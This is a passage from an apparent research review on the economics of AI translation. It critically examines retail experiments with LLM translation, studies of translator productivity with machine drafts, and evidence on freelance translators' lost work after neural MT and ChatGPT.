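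The company's data science team reported that customer satisfaction was 5.2% higher with translation. The measure is a single question at the end of the chat about whether the customer was satisfied. Fang and colleagues could not verify the figure, and the company reported no test of statistical significance.

If the figure is right, it is surprisingly small for a switch from a foreign language to the customer's own. Some customers in the comparison group may have pasted the agent's replies into a translation app. Others may have cared mainly about whether they got a refund.

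A company that could replace native-language agents with agents who use AI translation would pay about a third as much in wages for the same hours, so the savings could matter more than the effect on customer satisfaction. But the experiment didn't include a group served by native-language agents, so it can't show whether customers would accept the cheaper service as a substitute.

### Descriptions in five languages

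Many of the platform's own products come from Chinese suppliers, who tend to put a little Chinese text inside pictures instead of writing a separate description. Nearly half of these products had little or no descriptive text. In December 2023 an LLM wrote descriptions for about 45,000 of them in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. The platform showed these descriptions, above any existing text, to half of 4.8 million shoppers. Sales to that half were 2.1% higher than to the other half.

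Most of the gain probably came from having a description at all. In the English part of the experiment, the only part with data on description length, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words and did not change for products with longer ones. A shopper in Madrid who gets a Spanish description of a lamp benefits both from reading it in Spanish and from learning how tall the lamp is, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Still, a retailer with a Chinese catalogue and foreign customers has to both translate its descriptions and fill in missing details, and the LLM does both in one step.

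### The gain depends on what was there before

The chatbot's 16.3% increase in sales is by far the largest, but it has little to do with the quality of the chatbot's translation. Shoppers in the comparison group who asked about a product got an automatic notice that no one was available, because the platform kept its human agents for problems after a purchase. The chatbot could answer in any language, but getting an answer would have helped shoppers even if everyone spoke English.

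Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, but the difference could easily be chance. They conclude that the chatbot matched human service, which is a little strong, since the data are compatible with anything from 6% lower sales to 14% higher. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to human agents raised sales by 25% compared with no service and by 11.5% compared with human agents alone, though the second figure is only marginally significant.

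By contrast, Google ads with titles rewritten by an LLM got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Both falls are statistically significant, but the fall in sales is not. The LLM had no special training in advertising, and it replaced titles from sellers who knew which words attract clicks. For example, it removed "New Arrival" from the start of a title for sunglasses. The problem was the copywriting rather than the translation, so these results aren't evidence that translated ads don't work.

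The same technical team built all seven tools, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain such different results. Fang and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to what each tool replaced. This means no single percentage for translation can apply to every shop. A shop whose foreign customers have had nothing in their own language may gain far more than 2.9%, while one that already employs good translators may save on costs but gain no sales. Results from different studies are also hard to compare for this reason. For example, the 10.9% rise in exports on eBay doesn't show that statistical systems increase sales more than LLMs do.

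### More buyers or larger baskets?

Sales per shopper are the product of two numbers:

sales per shopper = share of shoppers who buy × average spending per buyer

Fang and colleagues find that more shoppers made a purchase, with no detectable change in how much each buyer spent. We would expect this if translation makes products easier to find. Someone who couldn't find a suitable coat before can now buy one, but someone who had already found a coat has no new reason to buy a second or a more expensive one.

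The evidence for this is strong for the chatbot and weaker for search. In the search experiment, the 1.2% rise in the share who bought explains less than half of the 2.9% rise in sales. The rest comes from a 1.5% rise in spending per buyer, an estimate too imprecise to show whether spending really increased. Average spending is also hard to compare between the two groups because the mix of buyers differs. If better search brings in extra customers who buy only a phone case, they lower the average and can hide an increase among everyone else.

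Spending per buyer clearly rose among shoppers who had spent less than the median in the previous 30 days, by 5.1% in the search experiment and by 4.1% in the experiment on descriptions.

These light spenders also account for nearly all of the extra sales. Better search raised their total spending by 7.5%, while heavier spenders did not spend any more. Similarly, spending rose by 8.2% among shoppers who had logged in less often and by 0.6% among those who had logged in more often. It rose by 5.0% among people with newer accounts and by 1.3% among those with older ones. This last gap could be due to chance, but customers with newer accounts also became 2.8% more likely to buy something, while those with older accounts did not.

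This is probably because regular customers have learned to cope with bad translation. They know which search terms work, and perhaps which sellers to go back to. A newcomer who types an ordinary Polish phrase and gets the wrong products may leave. Inexperienced buyers on eBay also gained more at first, but that gap narrowed over a year. The nine-day experiment was too short to show whether the same would happen here.

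### Did the extra buyers get what they wanted?

The sales figures above could include purchases of the wrong item, made because an LLM misread a shopper's query or invented a product feature. Fang and colleagues therefore tracked returns for a year and the share of ratings with four or five stars.

Neither measure changed detectably in the search experiment, and the data rule out an increase in returns of more than about 1.6%. Returns fell by 3.9% with the new descriptions, so shoppers seem to have understood better what they were buying.

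This is fairly reassuring, but such data miss many disappointed customers. Half of the buyers in the description experiment spent about $7 or less, and few people will send a $7 item back to another country. In the search experiment, only about one buyer in six left a rating.

### Limits of the retail experiments

Because assignment was random, the tools very likely caused the extra sales during the experiments. The value of those sales is less clear. The trials lasted between a day and two months, too short to show whether shoppers stayed loyal or merely bought things earlier than they otherwise would have.

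As with the eBay result, some of the sales may have come from rivals. The researchers found no significant change in shoppers' other purchases on the same platform, but they could not publish those results because the company considers them commercially sensitive. They had no data on purchases elsewhere.

The company's managers chose to test the uses that looked most promising. Fang and Yuan were consultants to the company during the project, and Zhang was its employee. Donati and Sarvary declared no conflict of interest. But the paper includes the failure with Google ads, which is some evidence against selective reporting.

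The paper's estimate of about $5 a year in added sales per consumer leaves out that failure, because it covers only the four uses with positive estimates. More than half of the total, $2.63, comes from search. The researchers got this figure by multiplying the 6.5 cents from the nine-day experiment by 40.6, the number of nine-day periods in a year. This assumes that a typical consumer searches in each period. It also extends a gain measured in three badly served languages to customers in general.

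The $5 is revenue, not profit, and the researchers lacked full data on what the tools cost. They note that the platform's use of its AI tools grew twentyfold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, to more than a billion requests a day, which suggests that the company considered them worth paying for. But many companies expanded their use of AI that year, and some must have done so without knowing whether it was profitable.

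### Evidence from other platforms

Few other consumer platforms have published experiments on translation. One exception is *Measuring the Effects of Human and Machine Translation on Website Engagement*, by Kovacs and DeNero (2022), who both worked for the translation company Lilt. Their experiment ran from November 2020 to January 2022 on the homepages of two free software projects. They randomly assigned visitors whose browsers were set to a language other than English to see a professional translation, output from Google Translate (a neural system by then), or only English.

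On the larger site, with 1.2 million such visits, both kinds of translation led people to scroll further, click on more text links and stay longer. Professional translation increased scrolling and clicks somewhat more than machine translation did. But neither increased downloads, which were the purpose of the site, and downloads fell with professional translation. Kovacs and DeNero suggest that many visitors had already read about the program elsewhere, or just pressed the large download button to try it. Because the software is free, being able to read about it first may matter less than it does for a purchase such as a coat.

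They also found that most of the benefit disappeared when the page opened in English by default and offered a button for the visitor's own language. Only about 2% of visitors used the button. On the larger site, nearly 10% of visitors who got an English-only page translated it with their browser, so the comparison group had some translation too.

Slator describes an experiment with online reviews in which 28% of participants who had a translate button used it. Those who did tended to care more about written reviews already. Displaying foreign-language reviews had a slight negative effect overall, so a shop might do better to show them only to customers who use the button.

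Most other platforms publish figures on how much their translations are used. Coursera's *Celebrating 10 million GenAI enrollments on AI Appreciation Day* puts enrolments in its AI-translated courses at 3.8 million, from 1.3 million learners, but some of those learners would have taken the course in English. Airbnb has made more than 550 million guest reviews available in users' preferred languages. It told Rasmusson, in *Airbnb breaks down Translation Engine progress*, that hosts can get more bookings as a result, but didn't say how many more. Reddit translates its discussions into 35 languages to attract new users. Yet its management considers new local communities the key to growth abroad, according to PPC Land's *Reddit hits 726m revenue as AI powered ads drive 70 growth*.

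In September 2025, YouTube's *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* reported that creators who added dubbed soundtracks got over 25% of their watch time from views in a language other than the video's main one. This share doesn't show how much dubbing increased viewing. If none of those people would have watched otherwise, dubbing raised total watch time by about a third, adding 25 hours to every 75. If all of them would have watched the original with subtitles, it added nothing. The creators also chose to add the soundtracks, and those with many foreign fans had the most reason to.

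YouTube has since opened automatic dubbing to everyone, in 27 languages. In December 2025 an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video, according to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. But YouTube generates the dubs automatically when a creator uploads a video, and viewers can switch back to the original soundtrack, according to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*. The figure may therefore include people who didn't want the dub but didn't bother to turn it off.

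## How much faster do professional translators work with AI?

Professional translators usually work faster when they start from a machine's draft, but the measured gains range from nothing to more than double the speed. In a 2024 online experiment, translators with an LLM finished short texts in 31% less time than those without one. In a Finnish public translation office that year, translators worked 14% faster with GPT-4.

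The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the experiment's 31% is a reduction in time and the Finnish figure is a gain in speed. If speed rises by a fraction s, the time needed for a text falls by s ÷ (1 + s). For example, a translator who goes from 500 words an hour to 750 is 50% faster but needs only 33% less time. A 31% reduction in time is therefore a 45% gain in speed, about three times the Finnish gain.

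### An experiment with thirteen LLMs

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 translators through the freelance websites Freelancer and Fiverr, 100 each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All had at least a year of professional experience, and over 70% had at least three. Each translated six short English texts, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated the first text unaided, to measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned translators to one of thirteen LLMs or to no model.

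The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers keep increasing it, so the main question was how much more a translator gains from a model trained with more compute.

The texts were 70 to 115 words long and included a parliamentary question about the harvest, summaries of economics papers and a piece of literary prose. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale. Participants got $10 for finishing all six texts, plus $2 for every translation with an average grade of 6 or more, so rushing could reduce their pay.

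The registration, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), listed the main outcome measures before the experiment began, which left less room for picking flattering results afterwards. The planned sample was 336 translators, slightly more than took part.

### Any model compared with none

Translators took 601 seconds per text on average without an AI model and 414 seconds with one of the thirteen models. The true reduction in time could plausibly be from 14% to 48%. The range is wide because only 108 of the 1,500 texts were translated without a model.

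The average grade was 4.7 with a model and 4.5 without, a difference that is statistically significant only after adjusting for the language and the text. Translators with a model therefore don't seem to have saved time by handing in worse work. Still, 4.7 is well below the 6 that earned a bonus, and some of these translations would probably have needed more work before a client could publish them.

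### What more compute adds

For each tenfold rise in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time and earned 16.1% more per minute. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. These figures compare translators who had better and worse models, whereas the 31% compares translators with and without a model.

The table works out what a hundredfold rise would mean if the same relation held for two tenfold steps in a row.

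| Outcome | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, main estimate | −12.3% | −23% |
| Time per text, estimated from the logarithm of time | −9% | −17% |
| Grade, in standard deviations | +0.18 | +0.36 |
| Earnings per minute | +16.1% | +35% |

The thirteen models spanned slightly more than a hundredfold range of compute, so the last column roughly describes the difference between the smallest and the largest. On the fitted line, across a hundredfold range centred on the average model, translators take about 465 seconds per text at the low end and 362 at the high end, which is 23% and 40% less time than they needed without a model.

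Predicting the time saved with models larger than those tested requires extrapolation. The main estimate subtracts 51 seconds for each tenfold increase in training compute, so after about eight such increases a translation would take no time. The logarithmic estimate avoids this problem by assuming a constant percentage saving, but it gives a smaller effect. Newer models have overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment, so translators who use the best current systems are probably outside the range that Merali tested.

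It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from compute itself. The study randomly assigned translators to models, but models with more compute may also be newer, with better data and more careful tuning. The 12.3% is in effect a correlation across thirteen models. Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, found a much looser pattern when they compared nine smaller models on medical text. Among models with 20 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), size didn't reliably predict translation quality. A 27-billion-parameter model built for translation beat all the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter models in three of four languages.

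The 16.1% earnings figure also shouldn't be read as a typical translator's pay rise, because it depends heavily on the quickest submissions. If the $10 is spread evenly over six texts, no text could pay more than $3.67, which at seven minutes per text is 52 cents a minute. Merali reports an average of $1.18 a minute. Individual rates can only average that much if some translators finished in a minute or two, perhaps after barely changing the model's draft.

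### Slower and faster translators

Merali also split the translators by how long they took on the first text. For each tenfold rise in compute, the slower half saved 21.1% of their time and the faster half saved 4.9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This comparison is the basis for the finding that lower-skilled translators gained about four times as much.

Both percentages, however, appear to use the average time of all translators as the denominator. That would exaggerate the difference between the two halves, because slow workers save more seconds even when a tool saves everyone the same percentage. The slower half saved about 90 seconds per text and the faster half about 21. The published regression implies that the slower half averaged about 600 seconds with a model and the faster half about 233. Measured against their own times, the savings are about 15% and 9%,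 so the slower half's gain was less than twice as large.

Speed on one text is also a rough measure of skill, because it ranks a hasty translator whose work met a minimum standard above a careful one who checked every term.

### GPT-4 in a Finnish public office

In *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025) studied the four-person translation team of Western Uusimaa during its normal work. Western Uusimaa is a Finnish county authority that provides health and social services and must by law offer them in both Finnish and Swedish. From March to June 2024, the translators translated half of each document from scratch and worked from GPT-4's drafts for the other half.

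The comparison covers 908 segments, the units (usually sentences) into which translation software divides a text. The team produced 2.40 characters a second when translating from scratch and 2.75 when post-editing, a 14% gain.

| Translator | Segments | Characters per second from scratch | Characters per second with GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 555 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −2% |
| B | 207 | 1.7 | 2.1 | +28% |
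| C | 102 | 3.5 | 7.2 | +102% |
| D | 44 | 2.2 | 2.6 | +18% |

Translator A translated most of the segments and was no faster with GPT-4, which pulls the average down. If the four translators are weighted equally, the average gain is 37%, but more than half of that comes from C, who contributed 102 segments. The other three averaged about 15%. In interviews, one translator thought GPT-4 sped up the work, one thought it slowed the work down, and two thought it made little difference overall.

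The tool was also barely set up. It handled one segment at a time without access to the rest of the document, and it had no term base, the list of approved terms that a translation office normally maintains. The translators accepted only 11% of the Swedish drafts without changes. A better setup might well have saved more time. However, Martikainen and colleagues point out that Macken and colleagues had already found a 14% gain in a real workplace, where translators used an older neural system to translate from English into Finnish.

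### Post-editing before LLMs

Companies were measuring large gains long before LLMs existed. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) ran a two-day test at the software company Autodesk, using a statistical system trained on the company's own past translations. Eleven translators working from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish were 74% faster on average when post-editing the system's output than when translating from scratch. Individual gains ranged from 20% to 131%. Autodesk's reviewers, who did not know how each text had been produced, found fewer mistakes in the post-edited ones.

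Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, misquote that result as a 74% cut in time, which would mean working nearly four times as fast. The correct cut is 43%. But their own experiment was better controlled. They hired 16 translators each for Arabic, French and German, and randomly chose which English sentences came with a draft from Google Translate, which was then a statistical system. Post-editing took less time in all three languages, and raters preferred the post-edited translations, but six of the 16 German translators were faster without the draft.

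Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed production logs of commercial work at the translation company TranslateMedia from January 2019 to June 2021, covering 90 million words, 879 translators and revisers, and 11 language pairs. Post-editing the output of neural systems was 66% faster on average than human translation. It was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish.

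A few very high speeds can distort such averages. In English-to-Polish translation, post-editing appears 18% faster across all jobs, but it was 4% slower without the extreme values. The second figure covers 89% of the post-editing jobs.

The other two neural studies in the table are small but well controlled. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) tested four translators at a Swiss bank. *DivEMT* (2022) compared 18 professionals who translated the same English texts into six languages.

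| Study | Software | Change in speed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plitt and Masselot | Statistical, trained on the company's texts | +74% | −43% |
| Läubli and colleagues, German to French | Neural, adapted to banking | +60% | −37% |
| Läubli and colleagues, German to Italian | Neural, adapted to banking | +9% | −8% |
| Terribile | Neural | +66% | −40% |
| *DivEMT* | Neural (Google Translate) | +32% to +119% | −24% to −54% |
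| Merali | Thirteen LLMs | +45% | −31% |
| Martikainen and colleagues | LLM (GPT-4) | +14% | −13% |

The gains don't rise from one generation of software to the next, even though the software improved a great deal, partly because the studies differ in almost everything else. For example, Autodesk's old system was tailored to the company's products and terms, while GPT-4 in Finland wasn't tailored to the county's.

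Autodesk's test also suggests a limit on how much time a better draft can save. Translators working from scratch spent only 19% of their time typing and the rest pausing, presumably to read, think and look things up. The machine's drafts cut typing time by 70% but pauses by only 31%. Once a draft is decent, most of the remaining work is checking it, which a translator has to do even when it's right. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, tested high-quality neural systems and found only a weak link between the quality of the draft and the translator's speed. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, translating from scratch was not significantly slower than post-editing in that experiment.

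### Why the gain varies

*DivEMT* best isolates the effect of the language pair, because every translator worked on the same texts. With Google Translate's drafts, speed rose by 119% for Dutch, 96% for Italian, 84% for Arabic, 71% for Ukrainian, 34% for Turkish and 32% for Vietnamese. With a weaker open-source system, the gain was still 95% for Italian but fell to 10% for Arabic and 14% for Ukrainian. The study had only three translators per language, so some of these differences may be between people rather than languages.

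**Text type.** Managers at TranslateMedia chose which jobs to send for post-editing, partly by how well the machine handled that kind of text. Some of the 66% gain may therefore come from easier texts. This could help explain why the second translator, who revises the finished draft, also worked 38% faster on post-edited jobs, although the quality standard was the same. Terribile suggests that those texts may have been simpler or better translated, or that some revisers took less care over them.

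**Quality demanded.** A translator who only has to make a text understandable can leave a clumsy sentence alone. At the Swiss bank, one of the two Italian translators was 8% slower with machine drafts but produced work of above-average quality. Läubli and colleagues take this as a sign that machine translation may help less when a translator aims for the best possible result. The slowdown was measured in only one person, but screen recordings also showed that the Italian translators made more stylistic changes than the French ones.

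Most professionals already use a translation memory, a database that finds earlier translations of the same or similar sentences. Because it handles repetitive sentences, machine translation has less time left to save. The bank's translators had their memory and term base in both conditions, and the software inserted a machine draft only where the memory had no close match. A 60% gain for French is impressive against that baseline. The Finnish comparison left out segments from the memory, about a quarter of the total, so its 14% figure applies only to new sentences.

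The time that a study records depends on what it leaves out. TranslateMedia's software ignored any period of more than two minutes without activity, so it missed long searches for a term in a browser. The Finnish researchers excluded segments with negative recorded times, which mostly arose when a translator came back to a sentence later. If translators notice some fluent mistakes in machine drafts only on a second reading, excluding those segments omits some of the time spent correcting them.

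### LLMs that correct drafts, and models that run offline

By 2026, language companies were using LLMs to correct drafts before a person saw them. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, tested such a system at their employer, the translation company Welocalize, on 71,262 segments in ten languages. The LLM corrects an existing translation using a style guide and examples of approved translations. Its output differed from the final human version by 11 or 12 edits per 100 words, compared with 21 for Google Translate and 20 for an LLM that translated from scratch with the same guidance. In a blind comparison, professional translators gave the top rank to the LLM's corrected version of Google's output 57% of the time and to Google's original 44% of the time.

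Nunziatini and Speroni did not measure editing time. Their result would nearly halve the work if time were proportional to the number of edits, but Terribile found no strong correlation between the number of edits and speed. At Autodesk, the translator who made the most changes was also the fastest. A single edit can take five minutes if the translator has to research a difficult term.

Their results also suggest that partial matches from a translation memory, which save human translators time, can require extra checking when an LLM edits them first. Welocalize's usual process uses a partial match as the draft wherever there is one. These matches made up 19% of segments but contained 33% of the severe errors. A sentence from last year's manual may describe last year's product, and the LLM seems to leave some of the outdated details in place.

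Some projects in defence, finance and patents forbid sending text to an online service, so translators can't use DeepL or ChatGPT. They may have to choose between a weaker tool that runs on their own computer and no tool at all. Balashov and colleagues tested nine LLMs that run on a single consumer graphics card, using 1,143 sentences from a guide to living with paralysis. By an automatic quality score, the best of them beat GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in German, Japanese and Chinese, and came close to it in Russian. All nine scored below the best commercial translation service, which was Baidu for Chinese and DeepL for the rest.

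Most of the models took 19 to 40 minutes to translate the whole chapter, or one to two seconds per sentence, so the computer's speed is hardly an obstacle. Again, nobody timed translators working with the drafts, so how much time they would save on confidential work remains a guess. The saving should be larger for people who previously had no machine draft than for those who already used an offline neural system.

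### From ten-minute texts to whole jobs

Merali's 31% probably overstates the time the same models would have saved in an ordinary working week, because translators also read briefs, research terms, ask clients questions, fix layouts and send invoices. Suppose a translator spends 60% of her hours translating and an LLM cuts that time by 31%. Her total hours fall by about 19%, so she can take on about 23% more work, compared with 45% more if the LLM cut all her hours by 31%.

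Short texts also remove problems that build up over a long document. A 90-page manual has to use the same word for the same part throughout, but consistency hardly matters in 90 words. (Sometimes a short text is harder. One of the experiment's passages contains the sentence "Host attended a game that season", in which Host is presumably a surname. A translator of the whole book would know that from earlier chapters.)

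The unaided translators were not working as they normally would, either. Participants rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 out of 5, so those who worked without a model may have lost a tool they used every day. If so, the 31% is the gain from using an LLM over working unaided, and the gain over translators' usual software would be smaller. Terribile cites the translation-software company Memsource, which described post-editing as the dominant method in 2020.

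Participants also had little to lose from a mistake, usually a $2 bonus at most, whereas a translator who makes an error in a contract or a dosage can lose a client, or worse. In Nunziatini and Speroni's tests, texts about medical devices had about three times as many serious errors per segment as marketing texts, so a sensible translator will read medical drafts more slowly.

Gains at work may also be larger, because translators who use one system for months learn where it tends to fail, and their employer can add a term base and examples. The Finnish team had done little of this when the study took place, while the bank's translators had already practised with their system for three months. So neither the 14% from Finland nor the 31% applies to every workplace. On this evidence, a time saving of 10% to 40% seems reasonable for suitable texts in well-supported languages, though some jobs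 will save no time.

Merali also uses the experiment to estimate gains for the whole US economy. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covers consultants, data analysts and managers. Both depend on how well results from short tasks carry over to real jobs.

### What a smaller skill gap could mean for experts

If machine drafts help weaker translators most, experts lose part of their advantage. Slower translators gained more at Autodesk, as they did in the 2024 experiment. Plitt and Masselot suggest that fast translators have less room to improve because they already work efficiently. Chance may exaggerate the pattern in their data, since a translator who happened to get hard texts when working unaided would look slow at first and then seem to speed up.

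In two smaller workplace studies, by contrast, the faster or more experienced translators gained more. In Finland, translator C, the fastest without machine help, gained the most by far. At the Swiss bank, the less experienced of the two French translators became about 31% faster with machine drafts, while the more experienced one became about 87% faster. Post-editing is a separate skill, and experts may be quicker to see which parts of a draft they can trust. Both studies are too small to settle the question.

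Even on Merali's numbers, better models narrow the gap between slower and faster translators slowly. The slower half took about 2.6 times as long as the faster half when both had a model. After a tenfold rise in compute, they would still take 2.4 times as long. If the rate per word stayed the same, hourly pay would rise by about 18% for the slower group and 10% for the faster group. If clients cut the rate by 15% in response, the slower group would earn about as much per hour as before and the faster group about 7% less.

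This calculation counts only experts' speed, but many clients pay them for knowing which mistakes in a patent or medical leaflet would matter. Merali does not report separate effects on grades for more and less skilled translators. If weaker translators can now produce a fluent patent translation with one crucial error, clients will find it harder to tell good work from bad by reading it. That could make experts with good reputations more valuable, but only to clients who know they need an expert.

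## What happened to demand for freelance translators?

Translators on freelance websites lost work after Google moved to neural translation in 2016–2017, and again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The size of these losses is much less certain. The most detailed study of ChatGPT's release estimates that translators got 9% fewer jobs and earned 30% less, but both percentages are easy to misread.

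### Why freelance platforms show effects early

On a freelance platform, clients post jobs, such as translating a brochure, and freelancers bid on them. Most contracts are short, so a client who switches to software doesn't have to dismiss anyone and can just stop posting jobs. An employer with translators on staff may take years to make the same switch.

Platforms also keep unusually good records. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026) uses data from a platform with clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries. The platform shows every job a freelancer has completed since registering, with the price, the client's rating, and the start and end dates. Researchers can therefore compare the months before and after ChatGPT came out.

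### Google's neural system, 2016–2017

Google introduced neural translation for some languages before others. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* (Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, 2023) used this as a natural experiment, comparing jobs on a large freelance platform in languages that had the new system with jobs in languages that did not. The number of translation jobs fell, both in the market as a whole and for individual translators. Together, these results make it less likely that the drop came only from translators leaving the platform or from newcomers sharing the same amount of work.

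The researchers call the fall "economically meaningful" in the summary of their later journal article, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, but give no percentage there. As with eBay's upgrade, the fall measures the effect of replacing an older system with a better one. If Google's competitors upgraded the same languages at about the same time, the fall also includes the effect of those upgrades.

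Some kinds of translation lost more work than others, but the researchers have described the difference in three ways. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a seminar abstract that appears to cover the same study, contrasts standardised jobs with creative ones. The 2023 paper contrasts analytical work with work that has cultural and emotional elements. The journal article contrasts regular translation with transcreation, which means rewriting a text, such as an advertising slogan, so that it works in another culture.

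The finding changed along with the labels. In the two earlier versions, demand for creative or cultural work fell less than demand for other work. In the journal article, Google's system had no detectable effect on transcreation, though a moderate fall would have been hard to detect if transcreation jobs were rare. A user manual belongs to the harder-hit group under any of these definitions, but a travel article could belong to either group.

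Yilmaz and colleagues then applied the same approach to ChatGPT, using data from 2022 and 2023. This time demand fell for both regular translation and transcreation, and by substantially more than in 2016–2017. Moving into creative work would have protected translators poorly from this second drop, although it looked like sensible advice after the first.

### Translators after ChatGPT

Qiao and colleagues compared translators with freelancers who design buildings, a field in which ChatGPT was of little use at the time. They matched people in the two fields on experience, number of past jobs, prices and ratings, which left a sample of 2,276. They then compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release.

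Qiao and colleagues estimate that translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs than they would have if their work had followed the same path as the designers', and that their earnings from translation fell by 29.7%. The fall in jobs was about 7% in January 2023 and reached 12.5% in September. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release.

The same method gives the opposite result for web developers, who got 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. The researchers say this is because ChatGPT could do most of a translation job but only parts of a web developer's, such as checking code.

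Other methods give smaller estimates of the fall in translators' jobs and earnings. When the researchers allowed each field its own trend over time, the estimated falls were 6.2% for jobs and 24.2% for earnings. When they used a weighted comparison group that tracked the translators more closely before the release, the estimates were 5.4% and 15.5%. All four estimates are statistically significant.

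### What the percentages measure

The data don't show that average pay per translation job fell by about 23%, even though 9% fewer jobs and 30% lower earnings would literally imply it. The two percentages can't be combined this way because of how the researchers calculated them.

The researchers used the logarithm of each translator's monthly jobs and earnings. But translators accepted no translation job in 81% of months (before matching), and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added something to every figure first, most likely 1. This common shortcut distorts the results when there are many zeros.

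The published estimate of a 29.7% fall in translators' earnings isn't a reliable measure of lost income, because the percentage depends on whether earnings are recorded in dollars or cents. It is converted from an average fall of 0.353 in the logarithm of monthly earnings plus one. The average translation job paid $320, so when a translator goes from one such job in a month to none, this logarithm falls from 5.77 to 0. If this happened in 6.1% of months and nothing else changed, the average fall would be 0.353, the same as the published estimate. If the same earnings had been recorded in cents, the fall would convert to 47%.

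The shortcut probably makes the loss of jobs look too small. Going from one job to none is a loss of 100%, but adding 1 to both numbers turns it into a fall from two to one, a loss of 50%. The real fall in the number of jobs may have been well above 9%. The simplest explanation for both results is that translators had more months without any work.

The shortcut may also explain an odd finding about experience. Translators with more past jobs than the median lost 13.6% of their jobs, compared with 4.3% for the rest. Qiao and colleagues suggest that experience had lost its competitive value, or that experienced translators anticipated the change and started to leave. But if every translator lost exactly a fifth of her jobs, and jobs arrived at random, the shortcut would show a fall of about 14% for someone who used to average two jobs a month and about 4% for someone who averaged 0.3. Those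 invented averages reproduce the published gap almost exactly, even though AI affects both groups equally in this example.

### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues built a model to explain why the same chatbot could hurt translators but help web developers. In the model, AI makes freelancers' work cheaper to do, but it also lets some clients manage without them.

In the model, n freelancers offer the same service, and AI can do a share a of the tasks in each job. Without AI, a job costs a freelancer c in time and effort, so with AI it costs (1 − a)c. The price of a job is

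p = S(a) − bQ

where Q is the total number of jobs that freelancers do and b measures how much the price drops when they offer more. S(a) is the most that any client would pay for a job. It falls as AI improves, because more clients can do the work themselves.

Each freelancer chooses how many jobs to do, taking the others' choices as given, which economists call Cournot competition. The number that maximises her profit is

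q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

and her profit is bq². A small improvement in AI lowers her costs at the rate c and lowers S at some other rate. While the cost saving is larger, she gets more jobs and more profit. Once S falls faster than costs, she loses both. Qiao and colleagues assume that S falls slowly at first and then ever faster, as clients learn from each other how to use the software. This produces a single turning point, which they call the inflection point.

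The table shows an invented example with nine freelancers, c = $40, b = 1 and S = 100 − 50a². The inflection point comes when AI can do 40% of the tasks.

| Tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Revenue | Profit after time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | $46.00 | $276 | $36 |
| 40% | 6.8 | $30.80 | $209 | $46 |
| 80% | 6.0 | $14.00 | $84 | $36 |
| 100% | 5.0 | $5.00 | $25 | $25 |

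In this example, the freelancer's revenue falls from the start, even while AI is still helping her. Competition forces her to pass most of the cost saving on to clients, so she is better off only because each job takes much less effort. A translator whose income is falling might reasonably disagree that she is benefiting.

The price per job always falls in the model, so revenue can't grow faster than the number of jobs. Web developers' reported gains of 6.4% in jobs and 66.5% in earnings don't fit that prediction, though the problem with logarithms makes the earnings figure unreliable.

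The researchers tested the idea with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If a field can't recover once AI has passed its inflection point, no field that lost work after the first ChatGPT release should have gained work from GPT-4. None of the 13 fields they studied did, but only three had lost work after the first release, and all three involve language (translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpreting). Translators' additional loss from GPT-4 was also small, about 2.5% of jobs, and only marginally significant.

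The model predicts that a field can't recover because its assumption about S allows for no new kinds of work. Yet in their conference paper, *AI and Freelancers* (2025), Qiao and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and Chen in which demand for writing services fell overall but may have risen for planning and review. The model also keeps the number of freelancers fixed, but in practice some translators will leave, and those who stay will get more of the remaining jobs. And since nobody can measure S(a) directly, the model can't predict when web developers will start to lose work too.

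### Other studies of the same release

Several teams studied ChatGPT's effect on freelancers at about the same time, mostly for broader groups of occupations than translation.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses data on every job post, bid and completed transaction on a leading freelance platform. The researchers sorted jobs into submarkets and compared those more exposed to language models with the rest. In the more exposed submarkets, clients posted fewer jobs. Freelancers also placed fewer bids, but bids fell by a smaller proportion than jobs, so there were more bidders per job.

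Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that employment and earnings fell for freelancers in highly affected occupations. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, estimated that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21%. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%.

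| Study | Platform and period | Comparison group | Result |
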